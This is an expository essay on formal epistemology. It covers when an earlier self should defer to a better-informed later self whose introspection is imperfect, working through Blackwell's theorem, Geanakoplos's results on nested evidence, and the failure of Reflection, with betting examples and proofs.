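# Whether to defer to a better-informed future self when introspection is imperfect

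## Blackwell's result and the self-knowledge it assumes

When a person can either make a decision now or leave it to her later self, who will have learned more by then, waiting seems obviously right if the learning itself has no drawbacks. Blackwell's result supports waiting under two assumptions. The later self must know everything the earlier self knows and more, and she must always be able to tell exactly what her evidence is. If both assumptions hold, the earlier self never expects to lose by leaving the choice to her later self.

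The usual proof of the theorem assumes that people can tell what their evidence is, which is a demanding condition. People often don't know something and don't realize that they don't know it. For example, a gauge sticks and its reader doesn't notice, or an alarm stays silent and nobody thinks about what the silence means. The proof does not cover such people. How much of the theorem holds for them is disputed, as is whether their imperfect self-knowledge is a fault.

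### Deciding now and deciding later

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum. A bettor can stake $1, which gains her $1 if the horse wins and loses her $1 if it doesn't, or she can decline the bet. She can decide before or after hearing a tipster's free forecast. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and gives Red Rum a 0.7 chance of winning if he forecasts a win and a 0.2 chance if he forecasts a loss. There are then four possibilities, because the horse may win or lose after either forecast.

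| State | Probability | Bet now | Hear the tip, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a win, horse wins | 0.35 | +1 | +1 |
| Forecast of a win, horse loses | 0.15 | −1 | −1 |
| Forecast of a loss, horse wins | 0.10 | +1 | 0 |
| Forecast of a loss, horse loses | 0.40 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | | −0.10 | +0.20 |

If she decides now, she should stay out, for an expected payoff of 0. If she waits, she will bet after a favourable forecast and stay out after an unfavourable one, for an expected payoff of 20 cents. She may still regret waiting, since in the second row she loses a dollar by following the forecast that she would otherwise have kept, but the theorem concerns only what she should expect beforehand.

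Weatherson (2026) sets out the general case in *Deference and Infinite Frames* using the following definitions. A *state* (or world) is one complete way things might be, and a proposition is a set of states. Assume there are finitely many states, and that the earlier self assigns each state w a probability π(w). An *evidence function* E maps each state w to the set E(w) of states that the later self's evidence leaves open when w is actual. The later self *conditionalizes*, meaning she adopts the earlier self's probabilities conditional on E(w). A *fixed option* is an act that carries a payoff for each state, whatever the later self comes to believe. A *strategy* picks an option in each state, and must pick the same option wherever the evidence is the same. Weatherson calls a strategy recommended if, in every state, the option it picks has the highest expected payoff by the later self's probabilities.

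The claim at issue is that, for every choice among fixed options, the earlier self expects the later self's choice to do at least as well as any single option. Epistemologists call this claim *Value*.

Call evidence *partitional* if the possible bodies of evidence divide the states into non-overlapping cells, so that the later self learns which cell she is in and nothing more. (The tip divides the table into its upper two rows and its lower two.) For partitional evidence Value has a short proof. Take any fixed option O and any cell C with positive probability, and let S be the option that the later self picks on learning C. She picks S because nothing has a higher expected payoff given C. So, adding over the states w in C:

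Σ π(w | C) · S(w) ≥ Σ π(w | C) · O(w)

Multiplying both sides by π(C) turns each π(w | C) into π(w). Because every state lies in exactly one cell, adding the resulting inequalities over all cells gives the expected payoff of letting the later self choose on the left and the expected payoff of O on the right, which completes the proof.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each of the fifty US states will do at least as well overall as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country. It has no advantage only if a single regime is best in every state, just as the later self has no advantage only if a single option is best in every cell.

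Much the same argument applies to two later selves. The first is *better informed* than the second if, in every state, her evidence rules out every state that the second's rules out (having the same evidence counts). If both have partitional evidence, the first's cells subdivide the second's, and running the proof inside each of the second's cells shows that the first does at least as well in expectation. The converse also holds. Suppose that in some state w the first's evidence leaves open a state v that the second's rules out. Suppose also that w and v each have probability ½, and that both selves are offered a bet that gains $1 in w and loses $2 in v. The second can tell w from v, so she bets only in w and expects 50 cents. The first can't tell them apart, so she declines and gets nothing.

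The proof also relies on assumptions that Skyrms made explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change the facts on which the payoffs depend. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The earlier self must also be certain that the later self will conditionalize and then act on her new probabilities. We will grant these assumptions for now, along with the assumption that the information costs nothing.

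### Blackwell's theorem and its relatives

Philosophers who write about deference often credit the result to the statistician David Blackwell, whose theorem is more general. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) defines an experiment as a set of probability distributions over possible readings, one for each hypothesis about the world. A statistician sees a reading and picks an action, and her loss depends on the action and on which hypothesis is true. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, she can attain with it every pattern of expected losses that she could attain with the other.

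Blackwell took this comparison from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and related it to a second comparison that does not involve decisions. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if the second's readings can be simulated by feeding each of the first's readings into a randomizing device that works the same way whichever hypothesis is true. He proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, but he could prove the converse only for two hypotheses and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, reported that Sherman and Stein had since proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction. This equivalence is now called Blackwell's theorem. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states it in modern terms: one signal serves every Bayesian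 decision maker at least as well as another exactly when additional randomization can generate the other from it.

Partitions are the case without noise. If one partition subdivides another, anyone who knows her cell in the finer one can work out her cell in the coarser one without the randomizing device. A noisy experiment also becomes partitional once the states include the readings. The tipster is unreliable, but the four states in the table still divide into two cells because the bettor knows which forecast she heard. The theorem therefore still applies when information is unreliable, since Blackwell's statistician always knows her instrument's reading, however inaccurate it is, and chooses her action as a function of it.

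Several people discovered the simpler result, that free evidence is worth having. Philosophers usually cite a three-page note of 1967 by I. J. Good, who was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954. Frank Ramsey had one in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published much later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. His argument uses a curve that plots the expected payoff of the best available act against the probability of the proposition that determines the payoffs. The curve bends upward, so spreading the probability out to either side of its starting point raises the average payoff. For Red Rum the curve is the larger of 0 and 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a win. Its height is 0 at the bettor's present probability of 0.45, but it averages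 0.2 over her two possible later probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. This average is the figure in the table.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) adds Hosiasson, a neglected Warsaw logician, to the list. In 1931 she argued that a bettor facing a series of gambles expects to gain at least as much if given a more detailed description of each case before choosing. Her argument covers a narrower class of decisions than Good's and relies on assumptions about frequencies that it doesn't seem to need, but Torsell finds the same core mathematics in both.

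### What a partition asks of the later self

The requirement that evidence be partitional is a strong assumption about self-knowledge. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, breaks it into three properties, which make its strength easier to see. Say that the evidence *settles* a proposition in state w if the proposition is true in every state in E(w).

- *Factivity*: the evidence never rules out the actual state. Formally, w is in E(w), so the relation "v is open in w" is reflexive.
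- *Positive introspection*: if the evidence settles something, it settles that it does. Formally, if v is in E(w), then E(v) is contained in E(w), and the relation is transitive.
- *Negative introspection*: if the evidence does not settle something, it settles that it does not. Formally, if v is in E(w), then E(w) is contained in E(v). Logicians call such a relation euclidean.

The formal versions follow from the verbal ones in a few steps. The strongest proposition that the evidence settles in w is E(w). If positive introspection holds, the evidence in w also settles that it settles E(w). It must then settle E(w) in every state v that is open in w, which means that E(v) lies inside E(w). If negative introspection holds, anything the evidence leaves unsettled in w is also unsettled in every state v that is open in w. So whatever the evidence settles in v, it also settles in w. Since it settles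 E(v) in v, it settles E(v) in w too, which means that E(w) lies inside E(v).

Together, the three properties imply that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. If v is open in w, the two introspection principles give E(v) = E(w). So if E(w) and E(u) share a state v, both equal E(v), and they are the same set. By factivity, every state is in its own set, so the sets cover all the states. Conversely, any partition has all three properties.

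Positive introspection is redundant here, because factivity and negative introspection already make evidence partitional. Suppose v is open in w. By negative introspection, E(w) is a subset of E(v). By factivity, w is in E(w), so w is open in v. Applying negative introspection again shows that E(v) is a subset of E(w), so the two are equal. An agent whose evidence is always true but not partitional must therefore violate negative introspection somewhere.

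Das points out that Good's proof assumed a partition. The later self rates her options by averaging over the states her evidence leaves open, while the earlier self rates the later self's choice by averaging over the states in which she would make it. A partition guarantees that these are the same states. If they differ, as they can without a partition, an option that looks best on the later self's evidence may be a poor one in the states where she picks it.

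### The ozone layer

The smallest example of non-partitional evidence that is still factive has two states. It comes from the economist John Geanakoplos, whose paper dates from 1989 and appeared in a journal as Geanakoplos (2021), *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*. In state a the ozone layer is decaying, and in state b it is not. A decaying layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists would be surprised by the rays, look into their cause, and work out that the ozone was going. In b there are no rays, but nobody had thought to look for any, so nobody notices that they are missing, and the scientists remain in doubt. Hence:

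E(a) = {a}, E(b) = {a, b}

Factivity holds because each state belongs to its own set, and positive introspection holds because {a} is a subset of {a, b}. Negative introspection fails in b. The evidence in b doesn't settle that the layer is decaying, but it leaves open that the state is a, where the evidence would settle it. So in b the scientists don't know that the layer is decaying, but their evidence doesn't rule out that they do know.

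A single inference would repair this: "If the layer were decaying, we would have had a signal. We have had none, so it is not decaying." Anyone who reasons this way in b ends up with {b}, and the evidence becomes a partition of two one-state cells. Geanakoplos's general recipe replaces E(w) with the set of all states in which the agent would have had the same evidence as in w. An agent who knew the whole evidence function and which value of it she had received would conclude that she was in one of these states.

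How much the later self loses by missing this inference depends on whether she is compared with her earlier self or with someone who draws it. In Geanakoplos's example, each state has probability ½, and a bet gains 1 in a and loses 2 in b. The earlier self should decline and get 0. The later self bets in a, where she knows she will win, and declines in b, where she still gives each state probability ½. Her expected payoff is ½, so the earlier self does better by deferring to her. If the bet instead gains 2 in a and loses 1 in b, the earlier self would accept, with an expected payoff of ½. The later self accepts in both states and also averages ½, but someone who drew the inference from silence would decline in b and average 1.

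So the later self in this example does worse than she might have, but never worse than the earlier self, whatever the stakes. In b she has the earlier self's probabilities, so she can do no worse than follow the earlier self's best plan, and in a she picks whatever is best in a. This is a simple case of a theorem of Geanakoplos's about nested evidence, in which any two possible bodies of evidence are either disjoint or one contains the other. A failure of negative introspection removes the guarantee that came with the partition, but it is not by itself a reason to stop deferring.

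### The white wall

The scientists in the ozone story could have done better, but philosophers who reject negative introspection usually have in mind cases where the failure isn't due to carelessness. Das describes someone who is about to enter a room and look at a wall. She is 0.99 confident that the wall is red and the lighting normal, and 0.01 confident that the wall is white and lit by a red lamp. If the wall is red, she will see that it is, and her evidence will establish that it is.

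Suppose the wall is white. Then she doesn't see that it is red, and if evidence is always true, her evidence doesn't settle that it is red. But the wall looks just as a red one would, and she has no sign that the light is odd. So for all she can tell, she is seeing a red wall and her evidence settles that it is red. She doesn't know that the wall is red, and she can't tell that she doesn't know. Her evidence has the same structure as in the ozone example, with E(red) = {red} and E(white) = {red, white}.

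The argument depends on what Das calls evidence externalism, the view that evidence can entail substantial claims about the outside world and is not confined to how things seem. Every source of such evidence can fail without any sign that it has failed. An externalist must then say that the evidence in those cases either is false or falls short in a way the agent can't detect.

The option of false evidence does more damage to the case for deference. If the wall is white, the person's evidence rules out the truth, so E(white) = {red}, and she becomes certain that the wall is red whatever its colour. Das offers her a choice between two bets. The risky bet pays 1 if the wall is red and nothing if it is white, and the safe bet pays 0.995 regardless. Before looking, she prefers the safe bet because the risky one is worth only 0.99 to her. After looking, she is bound to take the risky one. She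 therefore expects, before looking, to lose 0.005 by leaving the choice to her later self, and one can construct similar bets against anyone who conditionalizes and gives some probability to receiving false evidence. If factivity holds but negative introspection fails, the same two bets favour waiting. If the wall is red, she takes the risky bet and collects 1. If it is white, her confidence in red stays at 0.99 and she takes the safe 0.995. Waiting raises her expected payoff from 0.995 to 0.99995.

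One can reject the externalist's starting point and hold that evidence is only ever about appearances. The wall looks red in both states, so her evidence is the same in both, and E(red) and E(white) are both {red, white}. This restores the partition, but looking now teaches her nothing new about the wall. This consistent position preserves the theorem by reducing how much anyone ever learns. On this view, a person who walks into a well-lit room and sees a red wall has no more reason to think it red than she had in the corridor.

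### An error or a limit

The ozone example and the white wall share a structure but have different interpretations. Geanakoplos treats departures from a partition as errors in processing information. People take signals at face value, forget things, ignore unpleasant news, or pay no attention when nothing happens. His paper begins with Sherlock Holmes and the dog that did nothing in the night-time, and he suggests that most economic actors resemble Dr. Watson. The agent in his models applies Bayes's rule correctly to evidence she has misread. If she were aware of her errors, she would refine that evidence into a partition. She could even learn from her own conduct, since with the first pair of ozone stakes she declines the bet only in b. If she knew her own plan and noticed herself declining, she could conclude that the state was b.

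The other reading places the failure in the evidence. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) identifies a person's total evidence with the total content of what she knows, and argues that imprecise perception limits what she knows about her own knowledge. In his simplest model, three positions x, y and z lie in a row, and an agent can rule out a position only if it is more than one step from her own. At x her evidence is {x, y}, and at y it is all three. So at x her evidence rules out z, but it leaves open that she is at y, where her evidence would not rule out z. She therefore doesn't know that her evidence rules out z, and even positive introspection fails. Williamson's models assume perfect logic, so the failure comes from the limits of her eyesight rather than from a mistake in reasoning.

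In *Evidence*, Dorst argues more generally that evidence can require people to be unsure what their evidence requires, and holds that negative introspection is untenable for states that require truth, such as knowledge. Ahmed and Salow contrast Geanakoplos's agents, who mishandle a partitional observation, with cases where the observation itself is not partitional. Such observations, they say, cause problems even for an agent with none of the weaknesses Geanakoplos lists.

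One reasonable way to choose between the readings in a given case is to ask whether the agent could have drawn the inference from silence. As Geanakoplos tells the story, the ozone scientists could have, since anyone with a detector can observe the absence of gamma rays. They didn't think to check, so their failure was an oversight. The person in front of the white wall would have to reason, "If the wall were red, my evidence would settle that it was; my evidence doesn't settle that; so it is white." She cannot establish the second premise, because even if she knows the whole evidence function, she does not know which value of it she has received. If one grants externalism, then, her failure to draw the inference is not an oversight.

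Ahmed and Salow argue that acting rationally on a belief does not require knowing that one has it. They are replying to the objection that a person can't act on evidence she can't identify, which would make the later self's "choice" in these models a fiction. They cite Chrysippus's dog, which comes to a place where three paths meet, smells no trace of its quarry on two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog acts sensibly given its beliefs, though it has no opinions about them. The reply seems right on this point, but the later self then acts well on her evidence without being able to say what it was.

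The difference between the readings matters in practice to the earlier self. If the later self is merely prone to oversights, the earlier self can avoid deciding now by leaving a note, "no gamma rays by Friday means the layer is sound," which restores the partition. But a note that reads "if your evidence doesn't settle that the wall is red, conclude that it is white" doesn't help someone who can't tell when it applies. Some philosophers nonetheless think the later self's probabilities should follow a rule of that kind, and Weatherson reports an ongoing dispute over whether conditionalization is the right rule once introspection fails. If Williamson, Das and Dorst are right, even a later self who makes no mistakes can be unable to tell when such a rule applies, and the earlier self has to decide whether to trust her as she is.

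## When deference survives: evidence that is nested

The earlier self can sometimes trust such a later self without knowing what decision lies ahead, and a theorem by Geanakoplos gives the exact conditions. If the later self's evidence is factive, positively introspective and nested, she does at least as well in expectation as any less informed self whose evidence is partitional, whatever the prior probabilities and options. The earlier self is the simplest example of a less informed self with partitional evidence, since she has learned nothing yet and her partition has a single cell containing every state. The three conditions therefore guarantee Value.

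The converse also holds. If the evidence lacks any one of the three properties, for some prior and some choice among fixed options, the earlier self should expect to lose by deferring. The theorem assumes finitely many states and a rival with partitional evidence, and Weatherson shows it can fail without these restrictions.

The conditions do not include negative introspection. Every partition is nested, since two different cells never overlap, but nested evidence need not be a partition. In the ozone example, the two possible bodies of evidence, {a} and {a, b}, are nested but do not form a partition, because the first lies inside the second.

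### Why nesting is enough

Geanakoplos proves the theorem by induction on the number of states. The version below compares the later self with the earlier self, and the other cases follow from it.

With one state there is nothing to learn. Now let W be the set of all states, and suppose the result holds for every smaller set. Let N contain the states in which the later self learns nothing, so that E(w) = W. If N is the whole of W, she chooses with the earlier self's probabilities, and the two do equally well. Otherwise, pick a body of evidence that is as large as possible without being W, and call it C. Let R contain the states that are in neither C nor N. The three conditions ensure that evidence received in C stays within C, and that evidence received in R stays within R:

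- If w is in C, positive introspection puts E(w) inside C.
- If w is in R, E(w) contains no state from N. The evidence in such a state is W, so positive introspection would make E(w) equal to W and put w in N.
- If w is in R, E(w) contains no state from C. If the two sets overlapped, nesting would require one to contain the other. E(w) can't lie inside C, because by factivity w is in E(w), and w is not in C. Nor can E(w) be larger than C, because only W is, and then w would be in N.

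C and R are therefore smaller problems of the same kind, and the result already holds for each. Write L(w) for the payoff that the later self's choice brings in state w. For any fixed option O:

Σ π(w) · L(w) ≥ Σ π(w) · O(w), summing over C, and likewise over R.

If N is empty, adding the two inequalities completes the proof. If it isn't, let B be the option she picks in N. Her probabilities in N are the same as the earlier self's, so no option has a higher expected payoff over W than B. We then replace O with B in the two inequalities and add the states in N, where her payoff is exactly B's. This shows that she does at least as well as B over the whole of W, and therefore at least as well as any other option.

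If a rival has a finer partition, the same argument applies within each of the rival's cells. The later self is better informed, so her evidence always lies entirely within the cell she is in.

One can also think of the later self's behaviour as a plan that the earlier self amends step by step. She begins with the best single option for W. Within each of the largest bodies of evidence smaller than W, she then switches to the single option that is best there. She repeats this for the bodies inside those, and so on. Nesting ensures that the plan has a single option throughout each body she is about to amend, so no amendment can lower the expected payoff. Factivity and positive introspection ensure that E(w) is the smallest body of evidence containing w, so the finished plan matches what the later self will do.

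### What imperfect introspection costs when evidence is nested

The ozone example shows how weak the theorem's guarantee is. Suppose the two states are equally likely and a bet gains x in a and loses y in b. Someone who drew the inference from silence would bet only in a and expect x/2. If x is less than y, the later self also bets only in a and does just as well. If x is greater than y, she accepts the bet in both states, as the earlier self would. Her imperfect introspection then lowers her expected payoff by y/2, which is all she could have gained by waiting.

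If x equals y, the later self is indifferent in b. She expects x/2 if she declines there and 0 if she bets, and the earlier self expects 0. The theorem covers both cases because it holds for every way of breaking ties.

The white wall case has the same structure, and the gain from waiting can be large. Das, in *externalism and the value of information*, considers a bet that gains $100 if the wall is red and loses $10,000 if it is white. If the earlier self is 0.99 confident that the wall is red, accepting the bet beforehand has an expected value of −$1, so the earlier self declines. The later self accepts only if the wall is red, so waiting has an expected value of $99.

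Geanakoplos also describes these agents as people who update perfectly from a mistaken prior. On this description, each state includes both the signal and the condition of the ozone layer. The correct prior gives probability ½ to a decaying layer with gamma rays and ½ to a sound layer without them. The scientists act as if a decaying layer without gamma rays were just as likely as either of these, although it never happens. The theorem then identifies which mistaken priors are harmless, meaning that an agent who has one still does at least as well as someone who has the correct prior but receives no signal.

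### Two ways to lose

The table compares the ozone example with two others from Geanakoplos, each of which lacks one of the conditions. In every case the agent can accept a bet or decline it and get 0. The last column gives the expected payoff of someone who also knows which body of evidence she has received.

| Example | Later self's evidence | Probabilities | Payoffs of the bet | Decide now | Defer | Defer, with full introspection |
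|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | E(a) = {a}, E(b) = {a, b} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, −2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ozone, other stakes | the same | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Not nested | E(a) = {a, b}, E(b) = {b}, E(c) = {b, c} | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | −1, 1, −1 | 0 | −1/7 | 3/7 |
| Not positively introspective | E(a) = E(c) = {a, b, c}, E(b) = {b, c} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −2, −2, 3 | 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

In the example without nesting, {a, b} and {b, c} overlap but neither contains the other. In state a, the later self has ruled out c and gives b a probability of 3/5, so she expects to gain 1/5 from the bet and accepts. In c, she has ruled out a and accepts for the same reason. In b, she knows she will win. She therefore bets in every state. The earlier self declines because betting in every state has an expected payoff of −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7.

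The later self's evidence is always true, and in every state she knows more than the earlier self did. She still loses, because she never weighs the winnings in b against the losses in a and c together. The winnings are enough to cover either loss but not both, and in every state she has ruled out at least one of a and c.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Knowledge*, uses this structure in a sales trick. A seller offers a bet that pays $3 in the second of three equally likely states and loses $2 in the other two. To make this bad bet attractive, he adds free information. If the first state is actual, he tells the buyer that it isn't the third, and if the third is, he tells her that it isn't the first. In the second state, she learns that it is the second. A buyer who takes these true statements at face value always accepts, and loses a third of a dollar on average.

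She would escape the trap by asking what the seller would have told her in the other states. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, doubt that people often do this. They suggest that few newspaper readers imagine how an article would have read if the facts had been different.

The buyer could also do better by settling her plan in advance. The best plan, worth $1, is to bet only if she receives the evidence that identifies the second state. Rubinstein points out that with partitional evidence, it makes no difference whether she plans ahead or chooses after the evidence arrives. It does make a difference here, but to carry out the plan she would have to recognize which evidence she had.

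In the example without positive introspection, the later self loses for a different reason. In b she rules out a and thinks b and c equally likely, so she values the bet at ½ and accepts it. She accepts because she might win 3 in c, but in c she rules nothing out, so she values the bet at −1/3 and declines it. She therefore bets only in b, where she loses, and her expected payoff is −2/3.

Geanakoplos adds an opponent who knows nothing about the state but knows when she will accept the bet. He can safely offer it every time, since she takes it only when he wins. He makes money from her even though she always knows at least as much about the state as he does, and knows more in state b.

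Das gives a perceptual example in which both nesting and positive introspection fail. A wall is rusty red with probability 0.8, and crimson or cardinal red with probability 0.1 each. The viewer can tell crimson from cardinal, but can't tell rusty red from either. A bet gains $100 if the wall is rusty red and loses $450 otherwise. Before she looks, the bet's expected value is −$10, so she should decline. If the wall is crimson or cardinal, she rules out the other of those two, her confidence in rusty red rises to 8/9, and she accepts. If it is rusty red, she rules out nothing and declines. She therefore bets only when she will lose, and her earlier self should expect to lose $90 by letting her decide.

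### Why any failure is enough

Geanakoplos derives the converse from the two losing examples by giving probability zero to all but three states. This works for nesting because every failure of nesting contains a copy of the example. Suppose factivity and positive introspection hold, and E(w) and E(v) overlap at a state x but neither contains the other. If w were in E(v), positive introspection would put E(w) inside E(v), which contradicts the assumption. So w isn't in E(v), and for the same reason v isn't in E(w). Since x is in both sets, positive introspection puts E(x) inside both, so E(x) contains neither w nor v. Factivity puts each state in its own evidence set. Among these three states, the evidence is therefore {w, x} in w, {x} in x, and {x, v} in v, as in the example.

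Failures of positive introspection vary more, but a small change to the stakes covers them all. In any such failure there is a state b where the evidence rules out a but leaves open c, and in c the evidence leaves a open. Give the three states equal probabilities, and let the bet lose 2 in b, gain 3 in c and lose 4 in a. In b the later self accepts, as before. In a and c her evidence leaves a open, whatever else it rules out, so she declines, because a possible gain of 3 can't make up for an equally likely loss of 4. She bets only in b, so her expected loss is again 2/3. If factivity fails, bets like those on the white wall produce an expected loss.

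These losses don't require an unusual prior either. The sums depend only on each state's probability multiplied by its payoff. So for any prior that gives every state some probability, rescaling the stakes can produce the same loss, with the bet called off in all other states. An earlier self who knows her later evidence won't be nested can't rely on her prior to protect her in every choice.

### Memory that keeps its order

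Geanakoplos gives nesting a concrete interpretation in terms of memory. On this interpretation, the agent's knowledge consists of answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. She may remember more answers in some states than in others, but if she remembers one, she also remembers all those before it on the list. The list might run from the most important question to the least, or from the most recent to the oldest. Geanakoplos proves that factive evidence is nested exactly when one can describe it this way.

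His illustration has two reports, each good or bad, so the states are GG, GB, BG and BB. One agent remembers good news and forgets bad news. In GG she remembers both reports, in GB only the first, in BG only the second, and in BB neither:

E(GG) = {GG}, E(GB) = {GG, GB}, E(BG) = {GG, BG}, E(BB) = {GG, GB, BG, BB}

Her evidence is positively introspective, and it is factive because she never mistakes a bad report for a good one. But the sets for GB and BG overlap without either containing the other, because which report she remembers first depends on what the reports are.

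A second agent remembers both reports in GG and BB, where the pattern is simple. In GB she remembers only that the first report was good, and in BG she remembers nothing:

E(GG) = {GG}, E(GB) = {GG, GB}, E(BG) = {GG, GB, BG, BB}, E(BB) = {BB}

Her memory is also patchy, but she never remembers the second report without the first, so her evidence is nested. It meets the other two conditions too.

The two agents fare differently when they bet. Suppose the four states are equally likely, and a bet gains 3 if both reports are good, loses 2 if exactly one is, and is cancelled if both are bad. The bet's expected payoff beforehand is −¼, so the earlier self declines. The agent who forgets bad news accepts in GG, GB and BG, so her expected payoff is also −¼. The agent with the ordered memory accepts only in GG and GB, so her expected payoff is +¼. She still loses 2 in GB, but she gains 3 in GG and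 avoids the loss in BG by declining.

Ignoring unpleasant news doesn't by itself make someone easy to exploit. Forgetting a single piece of news when it is bad, as in the ozone example, still leaves the evidence nested, but the same habit breaks the nesting when there are two independent pieces of news. Two senses can fail independently just as two memories can, so those who think failures of introspection can be rational face the question of whether rational evidence must be nested. Das argues from such cases that it need not be, but others dispute this.

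In terms of memory, positive introspection means that if the agent remembers certain answers in one state, she must remember at least those answers in every state where they are the same. The agent who lost 2/3 has an ordered memory but breaks this rule. In b she remembers that the state isn't a, but in c she has forgotten this, even though it is also true there.

### When the later self knows what she is choosing

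Geanakoplos's second theorem replaces nesting and positive introspection with a weaker condition but needs an extra assumption about the later self. A set of states is *self-evident* if the agent knows that it obtains whenever it does, so that E(w) lies inside the set whenever w does. Evidence is *positively balanced* if, for every self-evident set, the bodies of evidence inside it can be given non-negative weights so that, for each state in the set, the weights of the bodies containing it add up to 1. A partition meets this condition because every cell can be given a weight of 1.

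Suppose there are three states, a, b and c. In a, the later self learns that the state isn't c; in b, that it isn't a; and in c, that it isn't b. Her possible bodies of evidence are therefore {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. They are not nested, and positive introspection fails. But the only self-evident set is the set of all three states, and each state belongs to exactly two of the bodies, so giving each body a weight of ½ balances them.

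All factive, nested evidence is positively balanced. The largest bodies of evidence within any self-evident set partition it, so we can give each of them a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The example without nesting is not positively balanced. In that example, a appears only in {a, b} and c only in {b, c}, so each of these sets needs a weight of 1. This gives b a total of 2, and only a weight of −1 on {b} could reduce that to 1. The negative weight corrects for the double counting that led the later self to lose.

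The extra assumption is that the later self always knows what she is doing, meaning that if she picks an option in w, she would also pick it in every state her evidence in w leaves open. In Geanakoplos's example, Watson doesn't notice whether the dog barked, but he still knows what he is doing if hearing a bark wouldn't have changed his decision.

With this assumption, factive and positively balanced evidence is enough for the later self to do at least as well as any less informed self with partitional evidence. The proof against a fixed option O is short. Take all the states in which she picks some option A. Because she knows what she is doing, this set is self-evident. For each body of evidence C inside it, A does at least as well as O:

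Σ π(w) · A(w) ≥ Σ π(w) · O(w), summing over C.

If we multiply each of these inequalities by the weight of its C and add the results, every state in the set counts exactly once, because each state's weights total 1. So A does at least as well as O over the whole set. Repeating this for each option she might pick covers all the states.

Neither assumption is enough alone. In the example without nesting, the later self bets in every state, so she always knows that she is betting, yet she still expects to lose 1/7. This supports Das's remark that certainty about one's own preferences doesn't make free evidence safe. In the example without positive introspection, the evidence is positively balanced, because one body of evidence contains all three states and can be given all the weight. But when the later self bets in b, she leaves open c, where she would decline, so she doesn't know that she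 is betting. She expects to lose 2/3.

The assumption about self-knowledge is also hard to satisfy for every decision. If evidence is factive but not partitional, then in some state w it leaves open a state v where the evidence would be different. As long as every state has some probability, there is a bet that the later self would accept in one of these states and decline in the other, so the assumption fails for that bet. The second theorem can therefore show that it is safe to defer to her on a particular decision, but not on every decision she might face. It doesn't apply to the ozone example with payoffs of 1 and −2, because the later self declines in b while leaving open that she is in a, where she would accept. Deferring to her is still worth ½, because her evidence is nested, and with nested evidence she doesn't need to know what she is choosing.

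## What deferring to an imperfectly introspective self requires of your probabilities

Geanakoplos's theorems identify the kinds of evidence that make a later self safe to follow, assuming that she conditionalizes the earlier self's probabilities on that evidence. One can also ask how the two selves' probabilities must be related for the earlier self to defer, without assuming anything about where the later self's probabilities come from.

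Philosophers usually treat this as a question about experts, meaning anything whose probabilities should guide one's own. A weather forecaster or a better-informed later self can be an expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every choice among fixed options, to let the expert's probabilities determine the choice. They compare this to granting power of attorney. On their proposal, deference consists in satisfying Value, and the task is to find an equivalent principle about probabilities.

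P_w is the later self's probabilities in state w, and P is her probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. "P(q) ≥ t" is a proposition, true in the states w where P_w(q) is at least t. The later self is *modest* in w if P_w gives some probability to states in which her probabilities are different. In the ozone example with equally likely states, her credence that she is in a is 1 when she is in a and ½ when she is in b. She is modest in b because she gives probability ½ to being in a, where she would be certain of a.

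### Why Reflection fails

The best-known principle of deference is *Reflection*. On the supposition that the later self has certain probabilities, one should adopt exactly those:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q), for every proposition q and every ρ she might have.

If the earlier self is certain that the later self isn't modest, Reflection and Value are equivalent. The bettor who waits for the tip on Red Rum satisfies both.

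Reflection fails in the ozone example. The earlier self will later have credence ½ in a only in b, where a is false. So her probability for a, given that her later credence in it will be ½, is 0, but Reflection requires it to be ½.

The same conflict arises with any expert who might be modest. Let ρ be a modest set of probabilities that the expert might have, so that ρ gives the proposition P = ρ a probability below 1, and substitute that proposition for q. On the supposition that P = ρ, the proposition has probability 1, but Reflection requires its probability to be ρ(P = ρ), which is less than 1. Haim Gaifman had connected modesty and Reflection in the 1980s. According to *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013), he proved that a strong form of Reflection, then known as Miller's principle, is equivalent to a constraint on classes of states in which the expert has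 the same probabilities. A modest expert gives some probability to states outside her own class.

The ozone example shows that Reflection requires more than deference does. The later self has lost nothing, and because her evidence is nested, the earlier self can safely defer to her at any stakes. A defender of Reflection therefore can't answer that nobody should defer to the later self, as they can with counterexamples involving people who expect to take drugs or forget things.

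Dorst explains the failure with a case that has the same numbers. You and Imani share your evidence, and one of you has the opinions that evidence supports. Imani is certain it's her, while you think it's equally likely to be either of you. If you suppose that the right credence in "it's Imani" is ½, you can infer that it's you, because Imani's credence is 1. You didn't have this information when you formed your credence of ½. It also counts against its being Imani, since ½ is the lower of the two values the right credence might have, and the right credence tends to be higher when the proposition is true.

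### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Adam Elga's *New Reflection* gives the expert the missing information before anyone copies her:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

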